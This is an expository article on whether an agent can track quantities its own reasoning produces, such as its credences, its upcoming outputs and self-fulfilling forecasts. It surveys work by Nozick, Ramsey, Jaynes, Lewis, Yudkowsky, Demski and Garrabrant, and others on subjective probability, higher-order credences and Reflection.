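# Whether an agent can track a quantity that its own reasoning produces

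## Three kinds of quantity that reasoning produces

A self-produced quantity is one that an agent's reasoning helps to determine while the agent is using that same reasoning to estimate it. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. One example is a woman's confidence that she locked her front door, when she is the one estimating it. Another is the decision she will make tonight about a job offer. A third is her chance of doing well in the interview, which depends partly on her own estimate if doubting herself makes her stammer. Philosophers have studied such quantities under self-knowledge and free choice, logicians under self-reference, and economists and sociologists under public forecasts that alter what they forecast. All of them face the question of whether an agent can have accurate beliefs about these quantities,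 and what would make those beliefs accurate.

### Tracking

Most estimates do not affect the quantity being estimated. If a thermometer outside a kitchen window reads 4 °C, the air would have been the same temperature without the thermometer. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% probability for tomorrow does not change the weather. Either estimate can be wrong, but because neither changes the quantity, a better instrument or more data would bring the estimate closer to it.

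A reading is useful because it depends on what it measures. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What is Evidence?*, describes someone who comes to believe that his shoelaces are untied. Light reflects off the laces into his eye and starts a chain of signals that ends in the belief. If the laces had been tied, the light would have arrived in a different pattern and he would have formed a different belief. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a machine that beeps whenever someone enters the winning lottery numbers but also beeps when someone enters losing ones, so the beep doesn't help identify the winning numbers.

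The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier made this kind of dependence the core of a theory of knowledge. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *Philosophical Explanations* holds that a person who knows something would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false, across the possible situations close to the actual one. Such a belief "tracks" the truth. Similarly, a numerical estimate tracks a quantity when it varies with the quantity and stays near it across the cases that could arise. An estimate can be accurate once without tracking the quantity, as when a stopped clock happens to show the right time.

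This definition doesn't require the quantity to influence the estimate. A room's temperature determines the reading on a thermometer, but the setting on a thermostat can also match the temperature, because the setting controls the boiler. With self-produced quantities, the estimate often influences the quantity, as with the thermostat, or the influence runs both ways.

### Credences, chances and scores

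In philosophy, a person's credence in a proposition is the strength of her belief in it, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) uses the term this way. A chance is a probability that belongs to the world, whatever anyone believes. For example, if a radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within the next 1,600 years, it would have that chance even if no physicists existed. Philosophers dispute whether there are such chances.

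One way to check credences is to compare them with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is easier to achieve than tracking. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated in the long run, even though her forecast is the same whether or not it will rain that day.

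A proper scoring rule is a formula that awards points to a forecast once the outcome is known, designed so that a forecaster expects no other report to earn more points than her true credence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write the condition as S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), where S(p, q) is the score she expects if she reports p while believing q. The rule is strictly proper if she expects a lower score from every report other than q.

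Their quadratic rule, for example, scores a forecaster at twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she gave. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.7 and she reports 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. The squares add up to 0.58, so she scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry. Given her credence, her expected score is 0.58. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9 for rain, she scores 0.98 if it rains but −0.62 if it stays dry, so her expected score falls to 0.50. Hedging at 0.5 also gives her an expected score of 0.50. An honest report has the highest expected score, assuming that her report has no effect on whether it rains. That assumption is safe for rain, but Oesterheld and colleagues study what happens when a report can affect the outcome.

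A reasoner can be uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs, even when it isn't missing any observations. For example, few people can say what the thousandth digit of pi is, although the definition of pi settles it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this logical uncertainty. Classical probability theory can't represent it, because the theory's ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. An agent that knows its own program but hasn't finished running it has this kind of uncertainty about the program's output.

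### Credences, outputs and outside events

The first kind of quantity is the agent's current credence. Suppose a woman leaving for holiday says she is 99% sure that she locked the front door, but then drives back to check, which she would never do for a 1% risk of a similar loss. She may never have been 99% sure, in which case she was mistaken about her own state of mind. Checking the door won't reveal that mistake, because the door may be locked even if her report was false. Her actions, or the bets she would accept, would be better evidence. Estimating a credence can also change it. When asked how sure she is, she pictures the key turning and becomes surer than she was before the question. It is also not obvious that she had an exact credence to misreport.

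Another kind is the agent's own upcoming output, which may be an answer or a decision. For example, a teacher might ask a boy what he will write down for 17 × 24 before he has worked it out. He needs no more facts about the outside world to find out. The natural way is to do the multiplication, but then he gets the answer at the same time as the prediction, so the prediction is no use as a forecast. Whether there is a shorter way is a serious question, for programs as well as for people. His prediction can also be wrong even when his arithmetic is right. If he predicts 408, which is the correct product, but then forgets to carry the 2 and writes 388, his prediction was false because it was about what he would write.

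With decisions, when what a person says doesn't match what they do, it is no longer clear whether the error is in the statement or the action. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list, followed by a detective who writes down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may be word for word the same. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book of that name, that when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. If the shopper's list has eggs on it and the basket has none, his mistake is in what he did. A person who says "I'll leave at six" usually speaks as the shopper, and can make the statement true by leaving. But people can also take the detective's view of themselves. A smoker who says "I know I'll have one by Friday" may be making a forecast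 from the last five attempts to quit, without intending to smoke, and by Friday may be using that forecast as an excuse.

The remaining kind of quantity is the probability of an event outside the agent, when that probability depends on what the agent believes. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank that was rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, the bank could not pay them all, and it became insolvent. By contrast, he noted in a passage that Financial Advisor quotes, predictions of the return of Halley's Comet do not influence its orbit. Merton called a belief like the depositors' a "self-fulfilling prophecy". His definition, reproduced in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, requires the belief to be false at first. But a belief can also raise the probability of something that was already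 fairly likely, and a forecast can defeat itself, as when a warning of a motorway jam sends enough drivers onto side roads to prevent it.

The following notation covers all of these. Let p be a credence or a prediction, and let f(p) be the probability of the event once someone holds or announces p. We call f the influence function. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) calls it a reaction function, a term from older economics work on public predictions. A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p, so p is still accurate once someone holds or announces it. In the ordinary case f is constant. For example, the probability of rain tomorrow is the same whatever the forecaster says, and that probability is the only fixed point.

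Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank run of their own, in which a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide in the light of it whether to withdraw their money. Their influence function is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the paper prints 0.3, the probability of a run becomes 0.246, so the forecast is about five percentage points too high. This would be true even if 0.3 had been an excellent estimate of the probability of a run with no forecast printed. To correct the error, the forecaster has to know how readers respond, and studying the bank's books more closely would not help. The product in the formula is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which are the fixed points. The paper could therefore print 10% or 90% about the same bank on the same morning, and either figure would be accurate once printed. Other influence functions have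 a single fixed point, or none.

When an answer affects the quantity it predicts, more than one answer can be correct. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.9 and, though only precariously, of 0.8. The oracle therefore can't choose among them on accuracy alone. In Heitzig's view, an oracle that picks one is making a decision about the founder's world on grounds she didn't give in her question. He also objects to asking how likely success would be if nobody learned the answer, because the founder asks in order to know, so that question describes the wrong world.

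A prediction can affect its outcome without being announced. The interview candidate who privately gives herself a poor chance may speak hesitantly as a result, which makes her chance poor. Her influence function depends on how her prediction changes her voice, while the newspaper's depends on how its readers respond.

### Agents that are part of the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to study these cases as part of estimation rather than set them aside as curiosities. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons, sees pixels in response, and can hold the whole game in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to understand and change. They argue that every actual agent is in Emmy's position, although many of the best theories of rational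 agency describe Alexei.

Suppose Emmy wanted a complete model of her world. The model would have to include her in every detail, and therefore include itself, since it is part of her. Her self-model alone would need to be as big as the whole of Emmy, leaving no room for anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the same work, puts it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The complete model would have to include all three kinds of self-produced quantity: her credences, which are states of her brain; her next action, which is a fact about the environment; and other facts that depend on what the model contains, because her beliefs have effects. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong.

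The argument about size rules out only a model that is complete in every detail. A coarse model may be enough for Emmy to know roughly how sure she is or what she will have for lunch. A program can even contain a full copy of its own source code, and some of Demski and Garrabrant's examples rely on this. But the program can have its code without having the result of running it, so it can still be logically uncertain about that result.

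How much an agent can track from the inside depends first on whether a probability is a fact about the reasoner or about the world. If it is at least sometimes a fact about the reasoner, can she be uncertain or wrong about it? When a belief changes the chance of the thing it is about, is there always a credence that stays accurate, and will anyone arrive at it? In logic, sentences about their own probability raise a harder version of this problem. Logical inductors, algorithms that price logical sentences as a market might, are a candidate solution, but how do they come to know their own prices? Outputs raise further questions. Can a program predict its answer without doing all the work of producing it? Can a person predict a choice while still making it, and should a theory of rational choice use such predictions if they are available? Experiments can test how well language models predict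 their own outputs. After that, it should be possible to say what an agent can and cannot know about its own reasoning.

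## Whether a probability is a fact about the reasoner or about the world

Nora tosses an ordinary coin and covers it before seeing how it landed. The result is already fixed, but she still gives heads a probability of 50%. Tom, who glimpsed part of the design, gives heads 60%. Both would give a probability of 10% that the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 4, although that digit could not have been different.

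*Probability is Subjectively Objective* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses both cases. When Yudkowsky wrote it, he believed that nobody knew the digit. Computers have since calculated pi past that point, so anyone who looks the digit up can replace the 10% with 0% or 100%. For everyone else 10% is still reasonable, and someone who declines to give any number might turn down a good bet, such as one that pays $1,000 if the digit is not 4 and loses $1 if it is.

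What Nora can track depends on whether her probability of one half describes the coin or Nora herself. If it describes the coin, she should study the coin to find out whether she is right. If it describes her, her own reasoning produces the number, and looking at the coin would give her a new probability without showing that the old one was wrong.

### Probability as a state of mind

On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure it by betting. If Tom will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if a coin lands heads, his degree of belief in heads is 0.6. Ramsey at first took this number to be a fact of psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he replaced that reading with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the value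 of an act's possible results weighted by their probabilities. On the earlier reading, 0.6 measures something in Tom's mind, whereas on the later one it is closer to being the number that makes his choices fit the theory. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, finds it unclear whether Ramsey ever denied that degrees of belief are real mental states.

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that people who look for probabilities in things are mistaking a state of mind for a property of the world. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he calls this the Mind Projection Fallacy. A person can commit it by taking something he has imagined for a real property of nature, or by taking his own ignorance as a sign that nature itself is undecided. Someone who thought the coin under Nora's hand was neither heads nor tails until she looked would be making the second mistake.

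Jaynes supports this with a calculation about events that occur at random at a steady average rate, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. Suppose the counter has clicked ten times in two minutes. His formula gives a probability of 252/1024, or about 25%, that exactly five of the clicks came in the first minute. The strength of the radioactive source, which caused the clicks, does not appear in the calculation. The answer depends on the two-minute total, which includes clicks from the second minute, and those can't have caused anything in the first. So the 25% measures what someone who knows the total can infer, not the strength of a physical influence.

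Yudkowsky (2008), in *Probability is in the Mind*, applies Jaynes's argument to a coin whose owner knows that it is biased but not which way or how much. A frequentist, who defines probability as the share of heads in an endless run of tosses, will say the probability of heads is not one half. A Bayesian, who defines it as a degree of belief, can still say one half, because the owner has no more reason to expect heads than tails. Yudkowsky then imagines a machine that tosses coins and gets heads half the time, watched by a robot whose eyesight lets it predict each toss with 90% accuracy. In his view, there is no real probability, whether 50% or 90%, and the robot just has more information than we do.

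He uses a card puzzle to show what goes wrong if we treat probability as a property of the object. A man draws two cards from the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If he says he holds at least one ace, the probability that he holds both is 1/5, since five of the six possible hands contain an ace and one of those contains two. If he says he holds the ace of spades, the probability is 1/3, and it is also 1/3 if he names the ace of hearts instead. Yet anyone with an ace must hold one of those two. This looks paradoxical only if we treat the probability as a property of the cards. The two statements rule out different hands, so they leave the listener with different information.

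On this view, when Tom says "my probability is 0.6" he is reporting his own state of mind. The report is false only if he has misdescribed that state, whatever the coin shows. The coin has no probability of its own for him to get wrong. His credence can still do better or worse than Nora's. Under the quadratic rule from the previous section, Tom scores 0.68 if the coin shows heads and 0.28 if it shows tails, while Nora scores 0.5 either way. These scores depend only on the credence and the outcome, so nobody needs to know a true probability to calculate them.

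### Chances and the Principal Principle

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a fair die has an actual 1/6 probability of landing on any given face. Another replied that precise enough measurements of the throw would predict the result. That is a good answer for dice but a less convincing one for atoms. Loewer (2004) observes in *David Lewis’s Humean Theory of Objective Chance* that quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both posit objective probabilities, although there is little agreement about what these are.

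The American philosopher David Lewis connected chances with credences in "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance" (1980), which he reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. His Principal Principle is roughly that a person who knows the chance of something should believe it to exactly that degree:

C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x.

Here C is any reasonable credence function before evidence comes in, ch(A) is the chance of A at a given time, and E is any further "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Before the toss, Nora knows that the chance of heads is one half, so her credence should be one half. Tom knows this too, but his glimpse is inadmissible because it is evidence about how the coin landed, not about the chance it had beforehand, so he can reasonably move to 0.6.

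Nora knows that once the coin has landed, the chance of heads is either 1 or 0. Under the principle, her credence should now be the average of the chances she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, which comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Her credence is still 0.5, but it no longer matches the present chance and is based instead on the chance the coin had before it landed.

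The digit of pi never had a 10% chance of being a 4, so the 10% can't have come from a chance. The principle is also of little help here because C is a classical credence function, which can't represent logical uncertainty. The digit is therefore the harder of the two examples to explain by appeal to the world. The 10% reflects the fact that Nora hasn't done the calculation.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and argued that we can do without chances even for coins. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) explain his argument in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*. Suppose Nora is about to toss a bent coin many times and thinks the order of the results makes no difference to their probability, so heads-then-tails is as probable as tails-then-heads. De Finetti called such beliefs exchangeable. For the first two tosses, she might give 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two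 tails and 1/6 to each mixed result. Her probability of heads on the second toss is initially 1/2, but rises to 2/3 if the first toss lands heads. She would have the same probabilities if she believed the coin had a fixed, unknown chance of heads and thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of events will predict and learn just as if she were finding out an unknown chance, whether or not there is one.

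The theorem shows that much ordinary statistical reasoning can do without chances, but not that there are no chances. Readers of the essay pressed this point, and the three authors agreed. They accept that chance is fundamental in some versions of quantum mechanics, and that nobody who gives those versions any credence should rule chances out. In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn offers an alternative to Lewis's account by reinterpreting de Finetti's position so that chances are something people project onto the world.

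If chances exist, some probabilities can be right or wrong about the world. The radium atom in the previous section had a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years. A physicist who put that chance at 0.6 would be wrong about the atom even if it did decay, and she could correct her estimate by measuring radium more accurately. When she says "the probability is 0.6", she is making a claim about the world. Nora can't be making that kind of claim when she gives heads a probability of one half, because she knows that the present chance of heads isn't one half.

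### Why nobody can choose a probability

If Nora's probability is in her mind, it may seem that she could change it as she pleases. Suppose she holds one of a hundred million lottery tickets and wonders whether she could make her probability of winning 90%. Yudkowsky finds it inadequate to reply that she won't because she would expect a worse score after the change. A man born with 90% confidence in his ticket would also expect a worse score from lowering it, so he would leave it alone even though it is badly wrong.

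Yudkowsky answers by separating where a calculation happens from what it is about. A calculator works out 2 + 3 in its circuits, but the sum concerns numbers, and a fault in the circuits would not change it. Suppose the calculator instead had to work out what it would display for 2 + 3. Any answer would then be correct, because if it displayed 42, 42 would be what it displays. Built in the obvious way, though, it would never display anything, because it would simulate itself until it ran out of memory. In the notation of the previous section, the question "what do I say the probability is?" has f(p) = p for every p, whereas "is the digit a 4?" has a constant f, because editing Nora's brain would not change pi.

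When Nora works out a probability for heads, she is thinking about the coin. The result depends on her evidence and on her prior, meaning the probabilities she had before that evidence, but it is not about them. Jaynes recommended always writing the background information into the formula, as P(A | I), but this does not settle the argument over the lottery. Nora and the man can correctly agree that the ticket has a probability of one in a hundred million given her prior and 0.9 given his, and still disagree about whether it will win, which she won't expect. Yudkowsky calls probability "subjectively objective" for this reason.

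He admits that Nora has to judge other priors by using her own, and that one draw won't show which probability was exactly right. A lottery could be repeated, but there is no long run to appeal to for the digit of pi. The argument therefore explains why she can't raise her probability by wishing, but the man with the other prior doesn't have to accept it. She can also be mistaken without being able to tell, because some other prior would have given the actual digit more probability and she doesn't know in advance which one.

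### What a credence of 0.6 is

This leaves open what sort of mental state Tom is in. On the usual Bayesian account, he has an attitude to the proposition that the coin shows heads, and that attitude has a strength of 0.6. Michael Titelbaum explains in his textbook *Fundamentals of Bayesian Epistemology* (2022) that someone can have 60% credence that a party will lose without having any proposition in mind that contains the number 60%. Nora's attitude has the same content as Tom's but a different strength.

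Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) reject this in *Belief about Probability*. They think that belief has no degrees, and that Tom simply believes that the probability of heads is 0.6. This probability is evidential, meaning that it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. They distinguish it from chance with an example much like Nora's coin. Suppose a fair toss has already decided whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin, and you don't know the result. The objective probability that the next toss lands heads is 0 or 1, and people may believe that it will to any degree, but the evidential probability is one half.

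One objection is that Nora and Tom have different evidence, so if each is right about what their own evidence supports, they don't seem to disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that a belief's truth can depend on something the belief isn't about. If two children in different time zones both think it is noon, only one is right, even if neither has ever thought about time zones. Similarly, the truth of Tom's belief depends on evidence, though the belief isn't about evidence. They add a rule that everyone should judge all such beliefs, including other people's and their own past ones, by their own current evidence. Tom should therefore count Nora's one half as false. If he tells her what he saw, she should count it as false too, even though it was perfectly rational at the time.

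One argument for the view that a credence is a belief about probability comes from how people talk. A man who says that rain is likely has asserted something about probability. He hasn't asserted "it will rain" to a high degree, since assertions don't have degrees. Anyone who trusts him believes what he said. The view also gives a simple reason why it is irrational to be more confident of rain than of rain or snow, which is that the two beliefs about probability can't both be true. On the rival attitude view, the contents "it will rain" and "it will rain or snow" are consistent, so the irrationality needs a different explanation. Lennertz, who is sympathetic to the belief view, notes that its explanation works only if the everyday idea of probability already obeys the mathematical laws, and critics say that this needs as much argument as the rival view does. Critics also object that animals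 and small children seem to be more or less sure of things without having any idea of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that a creature needs the concept of chance to have a credence, and think the requirement reasonable.

The two accounts differ on what Tom can get wrong. If a credence is an attitude with a strength, only his report of it can be true or false. If it is a belief about evidential probability, he can misjudge how far his glimpse supports heads, and that degree of support is a quantity he can track that does not depend on his opinion. On this second account, others can dispute his claim that "there's a 60% chance that it's heads", although "I'm 60% confident" is still a report about Tom.

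### Evidence that one can't read

The most common objection to the belief view starts from cases like the digit of pi. Lennertz calls it the inscrutable evidence argument and develops a version by the philosopher Jason Konek. Amy wonders whether the post office has delivered her package. She knows that it has if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3, and that a prime of that size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't done the calculation, so her credence that the package has come is one half. But she knows what the number is and how to do arithmetic, so her evidence already settles the digit. She therefore believes that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1, and doesn't believe that it is one half. So it seems that her credence can't be a belief about evidential probability.

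She could settle the matter in a minute. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so 2 raised to that power ends in 2. The prime is one less, so it ends in 1, which means the package has arrived. Her probability would have gone from one half to 1 without any new observation.

Buchanan and Dogramaci endorse a reply by Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson, who discuss a man with a credence of one half in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Moon and Jackson say he knows that its objective probability is 0 or 1 but believes that its evidential probability is one half. On this view, Amy would be confusing two kinds of probability. But Buchanan and Dogramaci also hold that evidential probability matches the credence of an ideally rational thinker with the same evidence. If that thinker knows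 all of arithmetic, her credence about the digit is 0 or 1, and so is the evidential probability. The reply works only if there is a standard of ideal reasoning that allows for unfinished calculations. Logical inductors, which a later section describes, are one attempt at such a standard.

Lennertz prefers to say that Amy accepts that the probability is one half without believing it. People often do this. An engineer may use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's are nearer the truth. A diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 for the tip may settle on $50 to save time, knowing that it is wrong by her own standards. Amy likewise accepts one half in order to decide whether to ask a neighbour to fetch the package. Lennertz leaves open whether such acceptance is a credence, though he leans towards saying it isn't.

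People can often decide what to accept, so if acceptances are credences, Yudkowsky was wrong to think that nobody can set a probability at will. Lennertz can answer that an acceptance is rational only if it helps with the inquiry, so it would be irrational to accept that a lottery ticket will probably win just because the thought is pleasant. If acceptances are not credences, then Amy has no credence of one half about her package, and by the same reasoning Nora has no credence of 10% about the digit of pi. If they said they had these credences, they would be wrong about their own states of mind. Nobody could detect the mistake from their bets, because each of them bets exactly as someone with that credence would.

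## Whether an agent can be uncertain or wrong about its own credence

Suppose a computer program that reasons by probability assigns rain tomorrow a probability of 0.87. It seems obvious that it should also assign a probability of 1 to the proposition that it assigns rain 0.87, since it can read the figure from its memory. Unlike the events in the next section, the rain doesn't depend on the program's credence, so the only question is whether the program knows what that credence is.

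One argument for having a program assign probability 1 to its stored record of its own credence is that a program that doubts this record should presumably also doubt the rest of its memory, the algorithm it is running and its own arithmetic. Classical probability theory has no account of how to calculate while doubting all of these, so the probability of 1 serves as a stopgap. The program can still be wrong about its credence, because memory chips fail, and if it updates in the usual Bayesian way, no evidence can move it away from a probability of 1.

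Being certain of a credence is also different from holding it firmly. If Nora knows nothing about a bent coin, she may give heads 50%, and one toss that lands heads will raise this to 67%. After a million tosses, half of them heads, she will again give heads 50%, but one more head will raise it only to about 50.00005%. She can be certain both times that her credence is exactly 50%.

### Probabilities of probabilities

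A higher-order probability is the probability of a statement about a probability. For example, P(P(q) = 0.87) = 0.9 means that an agent is 90% sure her credence in q is 0.87.

Whether an agent can be uncertain or wrong about its own credence depends on what a credence is. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act and take risks. People often misjudge their dispositions, whereas it would be hard to have a feeling of confidence without noticing it. In experiments, employers have favoured some CVs over equally good ones because of the race the applicant's name suggested. In Roush's view, an employer who does this while sincerely denying any prejudice is wrong about what she believes.

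Bets could reveal such a mistake. An experimenter can ask someone to bet on how she will bet on q, and then offer her the bet on q. She might cheat by adjusting the later bet to win the earlier one. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms, who defended higher-order probabilities, proposed making the stakes on q much larger so that cheating would not pay.

Many founders of the subjective theory distrusted higher-order probabilities, which are probabilities about one's own credences. Suppose Nora is 50% sure that her credence in rain is 0.4 and 50% sure that it is 0.6. If she takes each figure at face value, her overall credence in rain is the average, 0.5, a value she was certain it didn't have. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that such averaging always reduces the higher level to a single ordinary probability, so it can't represent a vague credence. If Nora is instead certain of her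 credence, all her higher-order probabilities are 0 or 1, and learning what her credence is can't change her mind about anything, so the extra level seems to add nothing in this case either.

The two levels of probability remain distinct when the inner probability belongs to someone else, or to the same person at another time. In the logician Haim Gaifman's theory, the inner probability is an expert's. If Nora thinks that a forecaster's probability of rain is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, her own can be 0.5 without contradiction, and hearing the forecast will change it. Skyrms used the same distinction to explain learning that falls short of certainty. Tom's glimpse of the coin raised his credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.6, though he could not have named any fact he had learned. On Skyrms's account, Tom's earlier self can treat "my new credence in heads is 0.6" as the fact learned.

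### Self-respect and Reflection

When the inner and outer probabilities are both the agent's own present credences, the matching condition is

P(q | P(q) = n) = n.

David Christensen uses "self-respect" for the requirement that, on the supposition that your credence in a proposition is some number, you give the proposition that credence. Suppose Nora gives a probability of one half to her credence in rain being 0.7, and a quarter each to its being 0.6 or 0.8. Self-respect requires that, on the supposition that it is 0.8, she give rain 0.8, and likewise for the other values. The average is 0.7, so she can have that credence, obey self-respect about rain and still be unsure what her credence is. According to *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024), she can't be unsure if she obeys self-respect for every proposition, including those about her own credences.

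Conversely, anyone who is coherent and certain of her credences obeys self-respect, because supposing something she is already certain of doesn't change her credences. This makes ordinary self-doubt look impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, also by Roush, discusses a doctor who has diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Suppose she is 90% confident in the diagnosis. It seems reasonable for her to think that an embolism is less than 90% likely, given that she is 90% confident in this state. But if she is certain that her credence is 90%, coherence requires that conditional probability to be 90% too. Andy Egan and Adam Elga advise her to lower her confidence and to believe only that she *was* unreliable. Roush objects that her earlier unreliability gives her no reason to change anything now.

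Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle extends self-respect to the future:

P_today(q | P_tomorrow(q) = r) = r.

It implies that today's credence should equal the average of the credences one might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. In Zollman and Dorst's example, an agent is 50% sure she will learn some fact. If she does, her credence in an event will be 0.6, and if she learns the opposite, it will be 0.2. Her credence today should therefore be 0.4.

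Reflection is a bad rule for people who expect to reason badly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the counterexamples, including a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Expecting to take the drug gives them no evidence that they can fly. In a subtler case, Nora is 90% sure that the magician Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and thinks that otherwise he will guess. He is so persuasive that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. Reflection requires her to give heads a probability of 1 on the supposition that she will become certain of it. She should give it 0.95, since Persi is 90% likely to know and has an even chance of guessing correctly if he doesn't.

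Briggs repairs Reflection by subtracting the amount by which Nora expects her future credence to exceed what her evidence supports. Here that amount is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The corrected formula follows from the probability calculus alone, so any coherent person satisfies it. It is still useful because the excess may be easier to estimate than the corrected credence. When Nora is certain that she will learn only truths and respond to them by the usual Bayesian rule, the excess is zero and Reflection holds as van Fraassen stated it.

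### Whether ignorance of oneself costs money

The main arguments that rational people must know their own credences use bets. Soshichi Uchii argued in 1973 that a coherent person must be certain of every credence she has. Suppose Nora's credence in rain is 0.8, but she is only 70% sure that it is. She will then consider 70 cents a fair price to sell a ticket that pays $1 if her credence is 0.8. Since it is 0.8, she must pay out $1, and she loses 30 cents whether or not it rains.

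Roush replies that the same argument would make it irrational to be unsure about a covered coin. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Nora, who hasn't seen it, sells a ticket on heads for 50 cents. She loses 50 cents in every situation in which the coin landed heads, but this shows only that she didn't know how it landed. A sure loss is a sign of irrationality when it occurs in every possible situation, but Nora's credence in rain, like the coin, could have been different. Uchii's argument holds fixed the credence she is betting on, so it leaves out the situations in which that credence isn't 0.8 and she would have won.

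A cleverer argument for self-respect uses bets that are void unless some condition holds. Suppose Nora's credence in rain, conditional on her credence in rain being 0.6, is 0.8. If her credence is in fact 0.6, she has two prices for the same ticket, 60 cents outright and 80 cents under the condition. A bookmaker can buy from her at the lower price and sell to her at the higher, and a small side bet gives him a profit even if her credence is not 0.6.

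Roush's way out is to replace self-respect with a rule she calls No Gratuitous Interference:

P(q | P(q) = n) = P(q).

Under this rule, the mere fact that Nora has a certain credence in rain has no bearing on whether it will rain. If her credence is actually 0.8, she gives rain 0.8 even on the supposition that her credence is 0.6. If her credence had been 0.6, her conditional credence would have been 0.6 too, so the two match in every situation. The rule applies only when she has no other relevant information about how her credences relate to the truth. Someone can follow it while badly mistaken about what she believes, so coherence alone doesn't require self-knowledge.

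Van Fraassen also defended Reflection with bets. In Persi's case, a bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on heads from Nora for 95 cents, with the sale void unless she later becomes certain of heads. If she does, he sells the ticket back to her for $1 and is 5 cents ahead however the coin landed. She thinks she is equally likely to become certain of heads or not, so she also accepts an even bet of 2.5 cents that she will. The bookmaker then makes 2.5 cents whether or not she becomes certain.

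Briggs thinks that this loss reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true, but someone who believes *that she believes* both only doubts herself, and may even be right. Incoherent credences lead to bets that lose in every possible situation. If Persi says tails, Nora has made only the opening bets and loses 2.5 cents, but those bets would have won her 97.5 cents if he had wrongly told her heads. Her loss is certain only because of how her beliefs will affect her later betting. Briggs sees nothing wrong with such doubt when the danger is real. But this defence covers only doubt about a future self, because Briggs assumes that agents know their present credences perfectly.

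Zollman and Dorst find a difficulty for the idea that an agent can be ignorant of her present credence. They imagine an agent who becomes certain of heads if a coin lands heads but stays at 50% if it lands tails. When it lands tails, she can't infer this from her credence, because she doesn't know whether her credence is 50% or 100%. They then suppose that she has to post a price for a ticket on heads and knows that she always posts her credence. When she sees herself write "50 cents", she can conclude that the coin landed tails. If she draws that conclusion, she is no longer ignorant, and if she doesn't, a bookmaker who reads her price can exploit her. So it seems an agent can stay ignorant of her credences only if the link between them and her actions is unreliable, or if she at least believes it is. This link may well be unreliable in people, but then it is less clear what their bets show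 about their credences.

Doubt about oneself can also help. Roush considers an employer who may have an unconscious bias against women. If she is certain that she is unbiased, she takes no precautions. If she is unsure, she removes names from applications, which is some burden. Roush assigns illustrative values to hiring well and to being right about oneself. The totals for the certain employer are 4 if she is unbiased and −3 if she isn't, while those for the unsure employer are 1 and 3. Uncertainty avoids the worst result, although burdensome enough precautions would reverse this.

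### Correcting a credence from one's own record

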